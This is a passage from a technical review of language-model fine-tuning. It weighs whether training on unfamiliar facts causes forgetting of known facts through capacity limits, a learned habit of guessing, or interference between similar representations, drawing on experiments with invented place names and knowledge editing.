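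Reinforcement learning produced the same pattern. Kang and colleagues gave 2 points for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one, so a blind guess among four options is worth $0.25\times2-0.75\times3=-1.75$ points on average. When abstaining also scored −3, guessing was the better policy, and the model guessed on unfamiliar questions. It abstained on them when abstaining scored 0.

These experiments show that the answers to unfamiliar examples shape later errors, but two details limit what they imply about forgetting. First, "unfamiliar" was defined much more loosely than SliCK's Unknown. It covered any MMLU question where the base model gave the correct letter a probability below about 70%, and any TriviaQA question it got wrong in more than six of twelve attempts. Second, Kang and colleagues did not track individual questions from before training to after it. Except for the one with misplaced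 "I don't know" answers, their models still answered most familiar questions correctly, so the results show no sign of a large loss of well-known facts.

Models also imitate the style of their training answers. Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, found that models trained on long, detailed answers sometimes began a response correctly and then invented details to fill it out. Models trained on simplified versions of those answers wrote less and invented less. This fits the idea of a learned habit. But Ghosh and colleagues also found that the wrong words often came from training examples about similar concepts, and more often after full fine-tuning than after LoRA. The blind guess Kang and colleagues describe depends on all the unfamiliar examples together, so it doesn't explain why the errors come from similar ones.

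### Training on known answers and training to abstain

If training on answers a model doesn't know teaches it to bluff, removing those answers should make it bluff less. The best recent test of this is a comparison by Becker and colleagues that varied only the share of known claims in the training answers. All three training sets contained 302 refusals and 1,777 ordinary answers, yet the model trained on known claims declined far more requests for biographies than the models trained on an even mix or on unknown claims only.

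The refusals came from prompts where too little was left to say after Becker and colleagues removed the claims the base model couldn't recall. In the known-only set, whether the model was trained to refuse or answer in full therefore depended on how much it knew. The other two sets had the same refusals alongside full answers made up partly or wholly of claims the model didn't know, so ignorance was a poor guide to when to refuse. Something similar happened to Kang and colleagues' third model, and it explains why a half-and-half mix was almost as bad as no known claims.

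Becker and colleagues also compared their full method, which keeps only claims the base model can recall, with ordinary SFT on the same dataset. In the biography test, nearly all the extra refusals by the model trained with their method were for people about whom the ordinary model had made false claims. On a test that mixes real concepts with invented ones, their model refused 66% of the questions about invented concepts, compared with 44% for the ordinary model, but a smaller share of its refusals were justified (71%, compared with 79%).

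*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) instead keeps the unknown facts in the training data. The researchers asked Llama 3.2-3B each training question five times, varying the example questions in the prompt. If all five answers were wrong, they added a marker meaning "I don't know" after the correct answer in the training data. They also gave these questions one sixth of the weight of questions the model always answered correctly. The model therefore still practised giving answers it didn't know, but it learned to flag them.

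On new questions, the fine-tuned model used the marker less often the better the base model knew the answer. The table compares the method with R-Tuning, an earlier method that also attaches an expression of uncertainty to answers the model doesn't know, but sorts questions only into known and unknown. HaluEval contains general questions, MedQA medical exam questions and SciQ school science questions.

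| Test | Correct answers flagged as unknown, R-Tuning | Correct answers flagged as unknown, new method | Accuracy, ordinary SFT | Accuracy, known questions only | Accuracy, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 50.2% | 11.4% | 31.0% | 29.5% | 29.8% |
| MedQA | 75.3% | 21.6% | 20.4% | 17.2% | 18.5% |
| SciQ | 44.4% | 3.7% | 62.7% | 63.9% | 62.6% |

The accuracy figures count against the idea that models forget known facts because they learn to bluff. Training only on questions the model could already answer gave lower accuracy than ordinary SFT on two of the three tests. If learning to answer without knowing did much damage to known facts, removing the unknown questions should have raised accuracy. The evidence is indirect, because the tests mix known and unknown questions and because training lasted only three epochs, probably too few for the model to fit most of the unknown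 facts. However, average accuracy was slightly higher than with ordinary SFT (39.2% compared with 38.0%) when the researchers kept the lower weights for unknown questions but left out the marker.

Together, these studies make a strong case that SFT can teach a model to guess when it should abstain, and that developers can alter this behaviour by changing the training answers to unfamiliar questions.

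### Why more guessing does not explain lost facts

Suppose a model has learned to answer whether or not it knows. When asked where Milan is, it will still say Italy, because that is the best answer it has. The habit affects what the model does when it can't recall a fact, but doesn't cause the recall to fail.

Gekhman and colleagues and Kaplan and colleagues both count correct answers, so a model that says "I don't know" scores no better than one that answers wrongly. A greater willingness to guess can therefore only leave accuracy unchanged or raise it through lucky guesses. It can't cause a fall from 93% to 78% on questions that the model used to answer correctly under every prompt.

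To explain the fall, the hypothesis needs a further premise: that training on unknown answers makes the model guess even when it has the fact. One simple way to write this is as a mixture,

$$p(y\mid x)=(1-g_x)\,p_{\text{recall}}(y\mid x)+g_x\,p_{\text{guess}}(y),$$

where $x$ is the question, $y$ is a possible answer and $g_x$, between 0 and 1, is the weight the model puts on its blind guess. Schulman's argument requires $g_x$ to be high only for questions the model cannot answer. For the model to lose Milan, $g_x$ has to rise for Milan too.

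$g_x$ would have to rise a long way. Suppose recall gives Italy a probability of 0.9 and Greece almost nothing, while the blind guess gives Greece 0.4 and Italy 0.05. Greece then overtakes Italy only when $g_x$ exceeds about 0.72. If recall gives Italy only 0.5, the threshold drops to about 0.59. The extended hypothesis therefore predicts one observed regularity, that facts the model holds less firmly are easier to lose. It doesn't explain what would raise $g_x$ for a famous city. One possibility is that training reduces the attention the model gives to the entity's name, which would weaken recall for all entities.

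The hypothesis also has difficulty explaining when the model forgets known facts. Guessing blindly is the quickest way to reduce the training loss on unknown examples, so a model should learn to do it early, before it has memorised many individual facts. Yet in both experiments the model forgot known facts only later, as it memorised the new ones, which Goldberg thought was harmless. A defender could reply that the habit of guessing keeps growing stronger with practice, but it would have to do so while the model needs it less and less.

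### A general habit and a conditional one

The further premise comes in two versions, which differ in when the model is supposed to fall back on guessing.

In the general version, training on unknown answers makes the model more likely to guess on every question of the same form. If it is asked which country a place is in, it gives more weight to the countries that were common in training and less to what it has stored about that place. Kaplan and colleagues assume this version when they argue that, under the behavioural account, unknown facts should do similar damage whatever the new names look like.

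In the conditional version, the model learns to guess only when the question contains a certain kind of name. Nothing in the training objective prevents this. Kang and colleagues' second model abstained depending on how unfamiliar a question was, without being told which questions were unfamiliar. Another model might use the look of a name as its cue. Goldberg describes a similar shortcut, in which a model meant to abstain when it doesn't know the answer instead learns to refuse all questions about people.

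The versions make different predictions about how training a model on invented places affects its answers about held-out known facts. The places can have names that resemble real ones, such as Bergadena, which combines parts of Bergamo and Pasadena, or identifiers such as Loc_fcfb46ee.

| Version | What the model learns | Real places after training on name-like entities | Real places after training on identifier entities |
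|---|---|---|---|
| General habit | Guess a country when asked where any place is | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls about as much |
| Conditional habit | Guess a country when the name looks like those of the new places | Accuracy falls | Accuracy hardly changes |

The general version fits the finding that familiar facts of the same type reduce the damage, since they reward the model for relying on recall. It is also consistent with some harm to other relations, if the habit of answering without knowing extends to questions in general. But it is hard to reconcile with a loss of at most about 4 points after training on a million identifier entities, because every one of them rewarded the model for naming a country it had no grounds to name.

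The conditional version doesn't have this problem, because real cities don't have names like Loc_fcfb46ee. But it makes the same predictions as localised interference in both columns of the table, so telling the two apart requires more detailed evidence, such as how the damage changes as the new names become more like real ones.

The wrong answers themselves could also help distinguish blind guessing from interference. If the model guesses blindly in the same way for all ordinary-looking names, its errors about Milan should follow the overall frequencies of the countries in the new facts. If interference is responsible, they should follow the countries of the new places whose representations are closest to Milan's. An experimenter could put all the Italian-sounding new places in Greece and an equal number of Spanish-sounding ones in Norway. Blind guessing would then place Milan in Greece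 and Norway about equally often, while interference would place it mostly in Greece. However, a narrower habit, such as guessing Greece for Italian-sounding names, would also place Milan in Greece, and little would then distinguish that habit from interference.

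## The interference hypothesis: learning about one entity disturbs similar ones

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on the invented fact that Bergadena is in Greece. The model has never seen the name, but may favour Italy because the name looks like Bergamo. A gradient step on this example raises the score for Greece and lowers the score for Italy by changing weights that the model also uses to answer questions about Milan. If the model represents Milan in much the same way as Bergadena, the step will also raise the score for Greece and lower the score for Italy when the model is asked where Milan is.

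One such step has a tiny effect. But a training set may contain thousands of invented places in random countries, and each one slightly shifts the country scores for Milan. Shifts towards different countries partly cancel out, but few favour Italy. Once another country scores higher than Italy, the model answers wrongly, although no training example mentioned Milan.

This harm to facts with similar keys is localised interference. The hypothesis has three premises:

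1. Facts share weights. A model has no separate compartment for each fact.
2. Similar entities have similar keys.
3. An update made for one key also acts on its neighbours.

The first premise follows from how gradient steps work, and there is direct evidence for the second. In *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2024) plotted Llama-3.1-405B's internal representations of the months of the year and found that they form a ring, with neighbouring months side by side. For a single layer, the third premise follows from arithmetic. The layer multiplies a key by a matrix of weights, so a change to the matrix that alters the output for one key also alters the output for any other key that is not perpendicular to it. This is useful when a model needs to apply what it has learned about one Italian town to another, but harmful when the two towns need different answers.

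The hypothesis predicts that teaching a model about new places with realistic names should damage its knowledge of real places with similar keys the most, and of more distant places less. Teaching it about places named by random identifiers should do little damage to its knowledge of any real place. The number of new facts should matter too, but mainly when the new keys are close to old ones.

Interference also fits several regularities from the earlier experiments. Training on well-known facts does little harm because the model already answers them correctly, so the error and the update are both small. Familiar facts in the training data could also reduce the damage by correcting the answers for similar entities. If training on Bergadena pushes the model's answer for Bologna towards Greece, and Bologna is also in the training set, a later step will push the answers for both Bologna and Milan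 back towards Italy. Facts that the model holds less firmly should be lost first, because the stored answer outscores its best competitor by a smaller margin.

### What counts as overlap

Two entities can resemble each other in spelling, in meaning or in the model's internal representation. Bergadena and Bergamo both begin with "Berga". Milan and Turin are spelled very differently but are similar in meaning, since both are large cities in northern Italy. The country of Georgia and the American state are spelled the same but differ in meaning.

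Under the localised interference hypothesis, spelling and meaning matter only to the extent that they make the model's internal keys similar. Spelling probably matters most for unfamiliar names, because the model has little else to build a key from. Famous names appear often in pretraining data, so the model has had many chances to learn keys that separate them from similarly spelled names.

Name-like entities such as Bergadena share pieces of spelling with real places, and the model may also treat them as places. Replacing them with random identifiers therefore changes spelling, apparent meaning and internal representation together. If the name-like entities do more damage, the result supports the hypothesis but doesn't show which kind of resemblance made the keys similar.

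Learning a new fact damages an old one only if their keys are similar and their answers conflict. If Bergadena were in Italy, for example, learning about it would tend to strengthen the correct answer for Milan. Answers can also be more or less alike, as real country names are more like one another than like random codes. Kaplan and colleagues varied both the kind of entity name and the kind of answer, and found that the kind of name made a large difference while the kind of answer made almost none.

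### Evidence that old and new facts share a store

The idea predates language models. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small neural network on sums involving the number 1 and then on sums involving the number 2. The network abruptly forgot the first set, as French (1999) recounts in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*. A second experiment, modelled on a study of human memory, had the same result. Researchers soon suspected that overlap between hidden representations caused the forgetting. *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks*, a paper from the early 1990s, describes a technique that significantly reduced forgetting by pushing the representations of successive items apart according to how much their correct answers differed.

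Zucchet and colleagues found that forgetting was also abrupt in networks trained on invented biographies. An eight-layer transformer had learned facts about 64,000 people in pretraining, and its performance on them collapsed within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. The collapse was worse when fine-tuning introduced more new people.

The attention patterns hardly changed. The last token of a name still attended to the rest of the name, and the position where the answer begins still attended to the name. This is evidence against the possibility that a change in the attention layers stopped the model from retrieving facts that were still stored.

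Zucchet and colleagues then reproduced the effect in a network without attention. It had one hidden layer of 256 neurons and learned to match 8,192 random keys to 30 possible values. Training it on new pairs quickly damaged its recall of the old ones. This is good evidence that changes to a shared associative store are enough to cause rapid forgetting, and that the forgetting probably happens in the feed-forward layers.

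Fine-tuning on people the model had already encountered did not cause this damage. In one run, the model initially recalled only about half of the facts about a large group of people who had appeared rarely in pretraining. Further training on that group raised the figure to nearly 70% without a sudden loss elsewhere. Training on new people therefore seems to be more disruptive than further training on familiar ones.

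These experiments are stronger evidence for the premise of shared weights than for the role of similarity. The people in the biographies were all of the same kind, and the small network used random 64-dimensional keys. Such keys typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.1 or −0.1, so the network forgot because of many slight, accidental overlaps, without any group of especially similar entities.

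The timing also complicates the interference hypothesis. The transformer lost most of its performance on the old people before it had learned much about the new ones, whereas in the experiments on real facts the loss and the learning happened together. Zucchet and colleagues point out that the pretrained model gave wrong answers about unfamiliar people with high probability, which training first had to correct. Large errors cause large updates, so interference could explain an early collapse, but a general change in how the model answers questions about people could also contribute. The mix of data probably matters too, since the main runs contained no familiar people. Adding some back reduced the final drop in performance but did not prevent the initial one.

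### Does the damage follow similarity?

If interference is selective, a new fact should affect some questions much more than others. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) tested how far the effect of learning a single text can spread. They generated 1,320 texts, each containing one of 12 keywords from four themes: colours, places, jobs and foods. They trained a model on one text at a time, inserting it into 20 to 40 consecutive batches, then measured how much the keyword's probability had risen after unrelated prompts.

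After learning a text that associated joy with the colour vermilion, the model also gave vermilion as the colour of human skin, sand and polluted water, replacing answers it had previously given with confidence. The effect was much weaker when the prompt belonged to another theme, such as jobs. When Sun and colleagues inserted two texts from different themes at once, the two keywords spread about equally, and there was no sign that the texts interfered with each other.

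The best predictor of the keyword's spread to other answers was the probability the model gave it in its context before training. The keyword tended to appear in other answers when that probability was below about one in a thousand, and rarely did when it was higher. This pattern held in three model families. It fits the idea that surprising facts do more damage because they require larger updates.

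The spread therefore varied with the type of question rather than the similarity of entities. A model that had learned to say "vermilion" whenever a prompt asked for a colour would produce much the same results. New information affected related questions most, which is consistent with both localised interference and a narrow form of behaviour cloning.

Nishi and colleagues examined internal representations directly in a study of knowledge editing, in which an algorithm changes selected weights to replace one fact with another. They trained a two-layer transformer on facts about 2,048 invented entities arranged in three independent circles. Each fact specified which entity lay one to four steps away from another, in either direction around a circle. The model recalled 94% to 99% of these facts, and its representations of the entities formed rings that matched the circles.

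A single edit could distort the rings, an effect Nishi and colleagues call representation shattering. They replaced correct answers with wrong ones at various distances around a circle. The table gives the average results for relations that the editing method was supposed to preserve. The distortion score measures the relative change in distances between the entities' representations.

| Steps between the old answer and the new one | Recall accuracy lost | Distortion score |
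|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 points | 1.8 |
| 2 | 67 points | 20.8 |
| 3 | 75 points | 25.3 |
| 4 | 75 points | 27.3 |

Even edits that corrected the model's mistakes reduced accuracy by about 22 points on average. Those that caused more distortion also reduced accuracy more, and a straight-line fit explained about 90% of the variation. Llama 3 8B showed a milder version of this pattern. When Nishi and colleagues edited its knowledge of the order of the months, edits that introduced larger errors distorted the ring of months more and further lowered the model's scores on a general reasoning test.

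This is strong evidence that changing one fact can disrupt the representations behind many others. It is weaker evidence that the disruption is greater for more similar entities, as localised interference predicts, because the distance in the table is between two answers to the same question, not between the keys of two entities. Editing also overwrites an existing fact, while fine-tuning on Bergadena adds one that contradicts nothing.

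In the invented world, the damage also spread beyond the edited relations. The corrective edits lowered scores by 22 points on the edited circle and by almost exactly the same amount on the two others. But all three circles contained the same 2,048 entities, so damage to an entity's representation could affect every question about it. The result is evidence against the harm being local to a relation, but it may still be local to an entity.

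### Is more similarity always worse?

Work on image classifiers seems to contradict the prediction that damage grows with similarity. In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020) trained networks on one task and then another, and found that the networks forgot the first task most when the two were moderately similar.

Two of their experiments seemed to give opposite results. In one, a network learned to tell two kinds of object apart, such as ships and trucks, and then learned a second pair. It forgot less about the first pair when the second pair were also objects than when they were animals. In the other experiment, the network first learned four categories, two animals and two objects, and then trained on two objects. It forgot the original object categories more than the animal ones.

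Ramasesh and colleagues explain the difference by what each network learned from the first task. Training only on objects does not teach a network to represent animals differently, so both kinds of second task overlap with the first. A network trained on both learns to separate them, which protects what it learned about animals when it later trains on objects. Forgetting also fell when they added a third category of assorted other images to the first task, which encouraged the network to separate unfamiliar images from the ones it had to classify. How similar two tasks look to a person is therefore an unreliable guide to how much they overlap inside a network.

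They also give a simple model of the process. Because most of the forgetting came from the layers nearest the output, the model freezes the features that the network computes from an image and trains only the final layer. The output $f(x)$ for an old image $x$ then changes in each step by

$$\Delta f(x)=-\eta\sum_{x'}\Theta(x,x')\,\frac{\partial L(f(x'),y')}{\partial f},\qquad \Theta(x,x')=\sum_{\mu}g_\mu(x)\,g_\mu(x'),$$

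where the first sum runs over the new images $x'$ with labels $y'$, $\eta$ is the learning rate, $L$ is the loss and the $g_\mu$ are the frozen features. $\Theta$ measures how much the features of two images overlap. If it is zero for every new image, the old output stays the same. But overlap alone doesn't cause forgetting. If the second task is identical to the first, the overlap is at its greatest, yet further training only reinforces the right answers.

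Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, varied overlap and agreement separately in a small artificial network. It had to squeeze 80 features into 20 dimensions while learning five tasks in turn. Their forgetting score is 0 when the network keeps all its earlier performance and 1 when it loses all of it. When successive tasks used separate features, the score was close to 0. When the tasks shared all their features, it depended on what the features meant for the answer:

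| Role of the shared features in the new task | Forgetting score |
|---|---|
| Same as before | 0.21 |
| Unrelated to before | 0.36 |
| Opposite to before | 0.33 |

So forgetting eases at very high task similarity because the answers agree. When an experimenter assigns countries to invented places at random, the answers don't agree in this way, however closely a new name resembles Milan. Forgetting should then keep rising as the keys become more alike, so the finding about intermediate similarity doesn't contradict the hypothesis. This suggests an extra test, because learning Italian-sounding places should damage the model's knowledge of Milan much less if the training data puts them in Italy than if it scatters them around the world.

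Kaplan and colleagues cite Masip and colleagues as finding that forgetting in classifiers involves reorganisation concentrated among semantically similar classes. The toy model supports part of this, since sharing features made forgetting possible. The experiment on a real image classifier gives less support. Masip and colleagues trained a vision transformer on ten classes of image, two at a time, and tracked the most important features for each pair. When each pair had its own output layer, overlap between features stayed fairly stable, and the main problem was that the network represented old features more and more weakly. But when training moved from dogs and trucks to the rather similar pair of cats and cars, the old features became stronger. Overlap seemed to matter more when all the classes shared one output layer, which is closer to how a language model works. These experiments are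 small, but they show that a network can forget without its features overlapping more.

### How local is "localised"?

In the 2024 experiment, some of the harm was to relations that were absent from the training data. The interference hypothesis can't explain this if only very similar entities, such as Bergadena and Bergamo, affect each other.

The interference hypothesis can explain errors on less similar questions if interference weakens gradually as similarity falls, rather than stopping at a sharp boundary. The keys of a village and a company probably overlap slightly, and slight overlaps can add up over thousands of updates, as they did in Zucchet and colleagues' network with random keys. Questions about different relations also share a format, so their representations may be similar near the point where the answer begins. And if training distorts an entity's representation, answers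 to every question about that entity may get worse, as in the circles that Nishi and colleagues edited.

Resemblance between entities may matter more than a shared relation, but how much each contributes is unclear. Training Qwen on a million identifier entities lowered its accuracy on real places by at most about 4 points, even though the old and new questions differed only in the name. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, training on a few thousand real but unfamiliar entities lowered accuracy on questions about entirely different relations by up to 6 points. The comparison is rough because the models and training differed.

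Stretching the hypothesis this far risks making it impossible to refute, because almost any two representations in a model overlap a little and every loss could be attributed to some overlap. To make it testable, an experimenter has to measure overlap before fine-tuning and use it to predict which facts the model will lose the most accuracy on. The prediction should also hold within a relation that was absent from training. For example, among questions about who founded an organisation, accuracy should fall most on those whose keys lie closest to the keys of the new places. If the losses there were unrelated to overlap, localised interference could still explain the damage near the new facts, but the wider damage would need another cause.

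## An experiment that varies name similarity and the number of facts separately

A larger set of unfamiliar facts usually brings more overlap as well. Among ten thousand villages that a model doesn't know, many will have names like those of places it does know. To tell the three hypotheses apart, an experimenter therefore has to vary the number of new facts and the similarity of their names independently. The hypotheses predict different results:

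| Hypothesis | Effect of adding more new facts | Effect of names that resemble real ones |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity limitation | More forgetting, whatever the names | No extra forgetting |
| Behaviour cloning | More forgetting until the model has the habit, whatever the names | No extra forgetting |
| Localised interference | More forgetting, mainly when the names resemble real ones | More forgetting |

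The row for behaviour cloning assumes a general habit of answering without knowledge. Kaplan and colleagues ran the experiment on Qwen 2.5-1.5B to test this version.

### Inventing the places

Kaplan and colleagues used a single relation, the country of a location, and always asked, "Which country is X located in?" In the main comparison, only the names differ between runs.

To make name-like entities such as Bergadena, they split all the real place names in their data into tokens and grouped the tokens by whether they came first, in the middle or last in a name. They then joined a random first token to a random last one, sometimes with a middle token in between, and discarded any result that was already the name of a real place. An identifier entity is the prefix "Loc_" followed by eight random hexadecimal characters, as in Loc_fcfb46ee.

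Kaplan and colleagues randomly assigned real countries to entities of both kinds, balancing the draws so that each country came up about equally often. The sound of a name therefore gives no clue to the country, so the model can learn each fact only by memorising it.

The training sets held between 1,000 and 1 million invented facts, alongside real places whose countries the model already knew. Forgetting here means the fall in accuracy on held-out known facts from its peak of about 98% during training. In every run the model learned all the invented facts and still got at least 90% of the training questions about the real places right, so less complete learning of one kind of fact can't explain differences in forgetting.

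### Forgetting depends on the names, not the answers

Fine-tuning on a million name-like facts lowered held-out accuracy by 39 points, to roughly 59%. Fine-tuning on identifier facts lowered it by 0 to 4 points at every training-set size from 1,000 to 1 million facts. The difference already appeared with small training sets, where name-like facts lowered accuracy by several points and identifier facts lowered it by almost nothing.

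Increasing the number of facts with similar names a hundredfold, to ten thousand, raised forgetting less than fourfold, to 10.3 points. This is plausible if the model forgets the facts with the smallest margins first and the rest are harder to dislodge.

Kaplan and colleagues then varied the answers as well. In some runs they replaced the real countries with invented names built from pieces of real ones, and in others with random codes. The table shows how many points held-out accuracy fell after training on a million facts.

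| Names of the new places | Real countries | Invented country names | Random codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name-like | 38 | 38 | 41 |
| Identifiers | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The type of name made a difference of at least 34 points, and the type of answer made a difference of at most 3. Training on codes did slightly more damage than training on countries, even though it did not make any country more likely. This rules out the idea that the model forgets where Milan is simply because training has made the names of other countries more likely.

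The table doesn't show that the content of the answers is irrelevant, because replacing the countries with codes removes only the few new answers that agree with the stored ones. With about 200 countries to draw from, a new place with a name like Milan's has only a 1 in 200 chance of being in Italy, so nearly every new answer already conflicts.

### Four degrees of resemblance

Bergadena and Loc_fcfb46ee differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to show whether forgetting increases with the amount of overlap or depends only on whether a name looks like a name. Kaplan and colleagues therefore created two intermediate kinds of entity by replacing one or two tokens in each name-like entity with tokens like those in identifiers. They trained the model on 10,000 facts about each kind of entity.

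Before any fine-tuning, they also measured how close the model's representations of the four kinds of name were to those of real cities. They took the hidden representation at the last token of each name, using 5,000 names of each kind, and calculated the average cosine similarity to real cities. As a check, they trained a linear classifier to separate real cities from things that are not places, and recorded the probability of "city" it gave each kind of invented name.

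| Names of the new places | Cosine similarity to real cities | Probability of "city" | Points of held-out accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | 0.45 | 0.29 | 2.1 |
| Name-like, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 0.50 | 3.8 |
| Name-like, one token replaced | 0.64 | 0.62 | 7.2 |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 0.71 | 10.3 |

Forgetting rises with overlap at every step. The overlap was there before training, so the forgetting can't have caused it. The similarities in the table are from the last layer, but the four kinds of name fall in the same order at every layer except the earliest. The classifier is weaker evidence because it gave this order only in the final layers, and when Kaplan and colleagues repeated the analysis twice with fewer names, one repeat showed no order.

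The similarity values are useful mainly as a ranking. Going from 0.45 to 0.58 adds 1.7 points of forgetting, while the smaller step from 0.58 to 0.64 adds 3.4, and the gaps between the values would be different if similarity were measured at another layer. Hidden representations in a language model often share a large component, so even unrelated words can have a cosine similarity well above zero. A similarity of 0.45 therefore doesn't mean that identifiers overlap heavily with cities.

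There are also only four kinds of name, so even if overlap had nothing to do with forgetting, ranking them by overlap and by forgetting would give the same order 1 time in 24. Comparing overlap and forgetting for each held-out place would be a much more powerful test, because these places differ in how close they are to the new ones, and a single run would give hundreds of data points.

### How much is left for capacity to explain?

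Name-like facts and identifier facts need similar amounts of storage, because the model has to tell apart the same number of names and attach answers from the same list of countries. By the earlier calculation, a million identifier facts need at most about 1.3% of the model's storage capacity. If new facts displaced old ones for lack of total space, the two kinds should do similar damage, but name-like facts did nearly ten times as much. A shortage of total storage can therefore explain at most the 4 points that the model also lost when it learned identifier facts.

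The held-out questions were all about locations, so the identifiers may have displaced other facts, such as those about songs or companies, without the test detecting it. But the capacity hypothesis gives no reason why a shortage of total space would affect those facts and not locations. Testing well-known facts from dozens of relations after training on identifiers could settle this. The capacity hypothesis predicts a small loss across all of them.

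A larger run with ten million identifier facts would also help test whether capacity is the limit. These facts would need up to 400 million bits, about 13% of the model's capacity at 2 bits per parameter. If the model is nearly full, forgetting should rise well above 4 points even though none of the names resemble real ones. If forgetting stays low, the model had spare capacity.

### Could a habit produce the same gradient?

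A general habit of guessing should do the same damage whatever the new names look like, so it can explain at most the loss seen after training on identifiers. With 10,000 facts, that loss is about a fifth of the loss seen after training on name-like entities, and with a million facts it is about a tenth.

This argument does not rule out the conditional version of the hypothesis, because a model could learn to guess only when it sees a string like Loc_fcfb46ee. This version can also account for the intermediate names if the habit spreads to other names according to their similarity, and the classifier shows that the model has the information such a habit would need. The model would then guess often about ordinary cities after training on thousands of names like Bergadena, less often after training on names with one or two identifier tokens, and hardly at all after training on pure identifiers.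 Interference predicts the same order for the four kinds of name.

One reply is that the model kept answering at least 90% of the familiar training questions correctly, and those questions were about real places with ordinary names. A habit triggered only by the look of a name should have affected those answers too. But training kept rewarding the right answers for those places, so the model may have learned them as exceptions.

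A better reply is that familiarity is a more useful cue for when to guess than the look of a name. In the experiments of Kang and colleagues, models fell back on a blind guess when a question was unfamiliar. The training set here contains familiar places, for which recall works, and invented ones, for which it doesn't, so a model that used familiarity as its cue would still answer correctly about Milan. A habit of guessing can explain the forgetting only if the model relies on the look of the name instead.

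The effect of scale also supports the interference explanation. A few thousand examples should be enough to teach a habit, yet the damage from name-like facts grew from 10 points at 10,000 facts to 39 points at a million. However, larger training sets also mean more gradient steps, so behaviour cloning could still explain the growth if the habit kept getting stronger.

*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* favours the behavioural explanation, because fine-tuning on unknown facts also reduced accuracy on relations that were absent from the training data. In another experiment that seems to support this explanation, Gekhman and colleagues replaced the answers to the Unknown facts, which made up half of the training set, with "I don't know". With the original answers, test accuracy fell from 43.0% at early stopping to 38.8% at convergence. With the new answers, accuracy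 on the questions the model attempted stayed at 61.8%.

The change no longer trains the model to guess, but it also removes the new facts, so interference predicts an improvement too. Nearly half of the original decline in correct answers remained. The model attempted 55.6% of questions, down from 58.7%, so correct answers fell from about 36.3% to 34.4% of all questions. This remaining loss came from refusals rather than false answers.

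### What the wrong answers could reveal

Errors from the existing runs could help distinguish interference from blind guessing. Kaplan and colleagues balanced the countries, so a model that guesses should spread its errors about evenly over them. Only about 1 in 200 errors should then match the country of the nearest new place. Under interference, matches should be much more common. If 30 of 300 errors matched, for example, guessing would be a very poor explanation, since it predicts one or two.

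With many new places, the nearest one may not dominate. A better test would add up the influence of all of them. For a held-out place $h$, each country $y$ gets the score

$$V_y(h)=\sum_{j\,:\,a_j=y}\bigl(\cos(k_j,k_h)-\bar c_h\bigr),$$

where $j$ runs over the new places whose answer $a_j$ is $y$, $k_j$ and $k_h$ are keys from before fine-tuning, and $\bar c_h$ is the average similarity between $h$ and all the new places. Subtracting the average removes the part of the similarity that all the new names share. If interference is responsible, wrong answers about $h$ should tend to be the countries with the highest scores.

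A more specific habit, such as guessing Greece for Italian-sounding names, could not easily produce this result, because countries were assigned at random and there was no such rule to learn. Kaplan and colleagues did not report which wrong answers the model gave, but they could find out without further training if they kept the fine-tuned models. The runs with random codes would be even simpler to check. If the model now gives a code as Milan's country, the error came from the new facts. If it answers Greece, which was not the answer for any invented place in those runs, training has probably damaged recall more generally.

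O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) have already traced errors to new facts in a different setting. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, they taught a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model twenty invented facts one after another, training repeatedly on the same statement of each fact. They examined 54 cases in which the model answered every question about an earlier fact wrongly. Of the 327 wrong answers in these cases, 225 (69%) contained material from a fact the model had learned later.

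New facts can therefore replace old ones in a model's answers, but O'Neill and colleagues did not test whether the new facts that appeared were the ones most similar to those they replaced. A model that repeated the facts it was trained on most recently, regardless of similarity, would make the same kind of error.

O'Neill and colleagues also caution that their training methods changed the model's weights by different amounts, and that larger changes tend to cause more forgetting. The same problem could affect the comparison between name-like and identifier entities. The model probably starts with a firm wrong guess about where Bergadena is, such as Italy, and no firm guess about Loc_fcfb46ee. Bergadena may also be harder to tell apart from thousands of other new names made of the same tokens. If name-like facts needed larger weight changes, they could do more harm even to the model's knowledge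 of places with dissimilar names. An experimenter could check by measuring the total weight change in each run, or by testing whether the extra harm is concentrated on places with the most similar names.

### Spelling or meaning?

Kaplan and colleagues call the keys of name-like entities "semantic", but the graded test doesn't separate meaning from spelling, because replacing tokens reduces similarity in both. If a name has only two tokens, replacing both leaves nothing of the original.

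Their similarity measure makes the two harder to separate. Bergadena ends with the same token as Pasadena, and they compared the representations at the last token. Some of the measured similarity may therefore come directly from the shared token rather than from the model representing Bergadena as a city. In a different set of tasks, Dang and colleagues found that shared wording spread errors more than shared meaning did.

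The interference hypothesis can hold whether names interfere because of their spelling or their meaning, but the cause affects which facts are at risk in practice. If it is spelling, training on unfamiliar medicines could damage facts about towns with similar names, whereas if it is meaning, training on unfamiliar towns with names from an unrelated language could damage facts about Milan.

The existing runs could partly answer this. The names of many famous cities are a single token. The invented names are built from pieces of longer names, so they probably share no token with those cities. If the model forgot those cities as often as cities that do share tokens with the invented names, shared tokens can't be the whole explanation. Famous cities also have larger margins, so the comparison would have to be between cities with similar margins.

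A full test would separate the effect of a familiar spelling from that of a familiar kind of thing. One set of facts could give place-like names to things that are not places, such as an enzyme called Bergadena with a country of discovery. Another could refer to places by identifiers and describe each one briefly in the question, for example as "a hill town with a cathedral". Measuring the overlap between keys beforehand would show whether more overlap goes with more forgetting in both sets.

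### Unlike names do not always protect

There is also evidence that old facts can disappear when the new ones look nothing like them. In *Continual Memorization of Factoids in Language Models*, Chen, Geng and colleagues (2024) ran nearly the reverse experiment. They taught Llama-3-8B 2,000 random pairs, such as the key e6395973 with the value 8219acf2, until it recalled all of them. They then trained it on another dataset and tested the pairs again. They did the same with unfamiliar facts from two collections of real-world questions, PopQA and TriviaQA.

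The table shows how much the model still recalled. LAMA, EntityQuestions and WebQA contain real-world facts, while GSM8K contains school mathematics problems.

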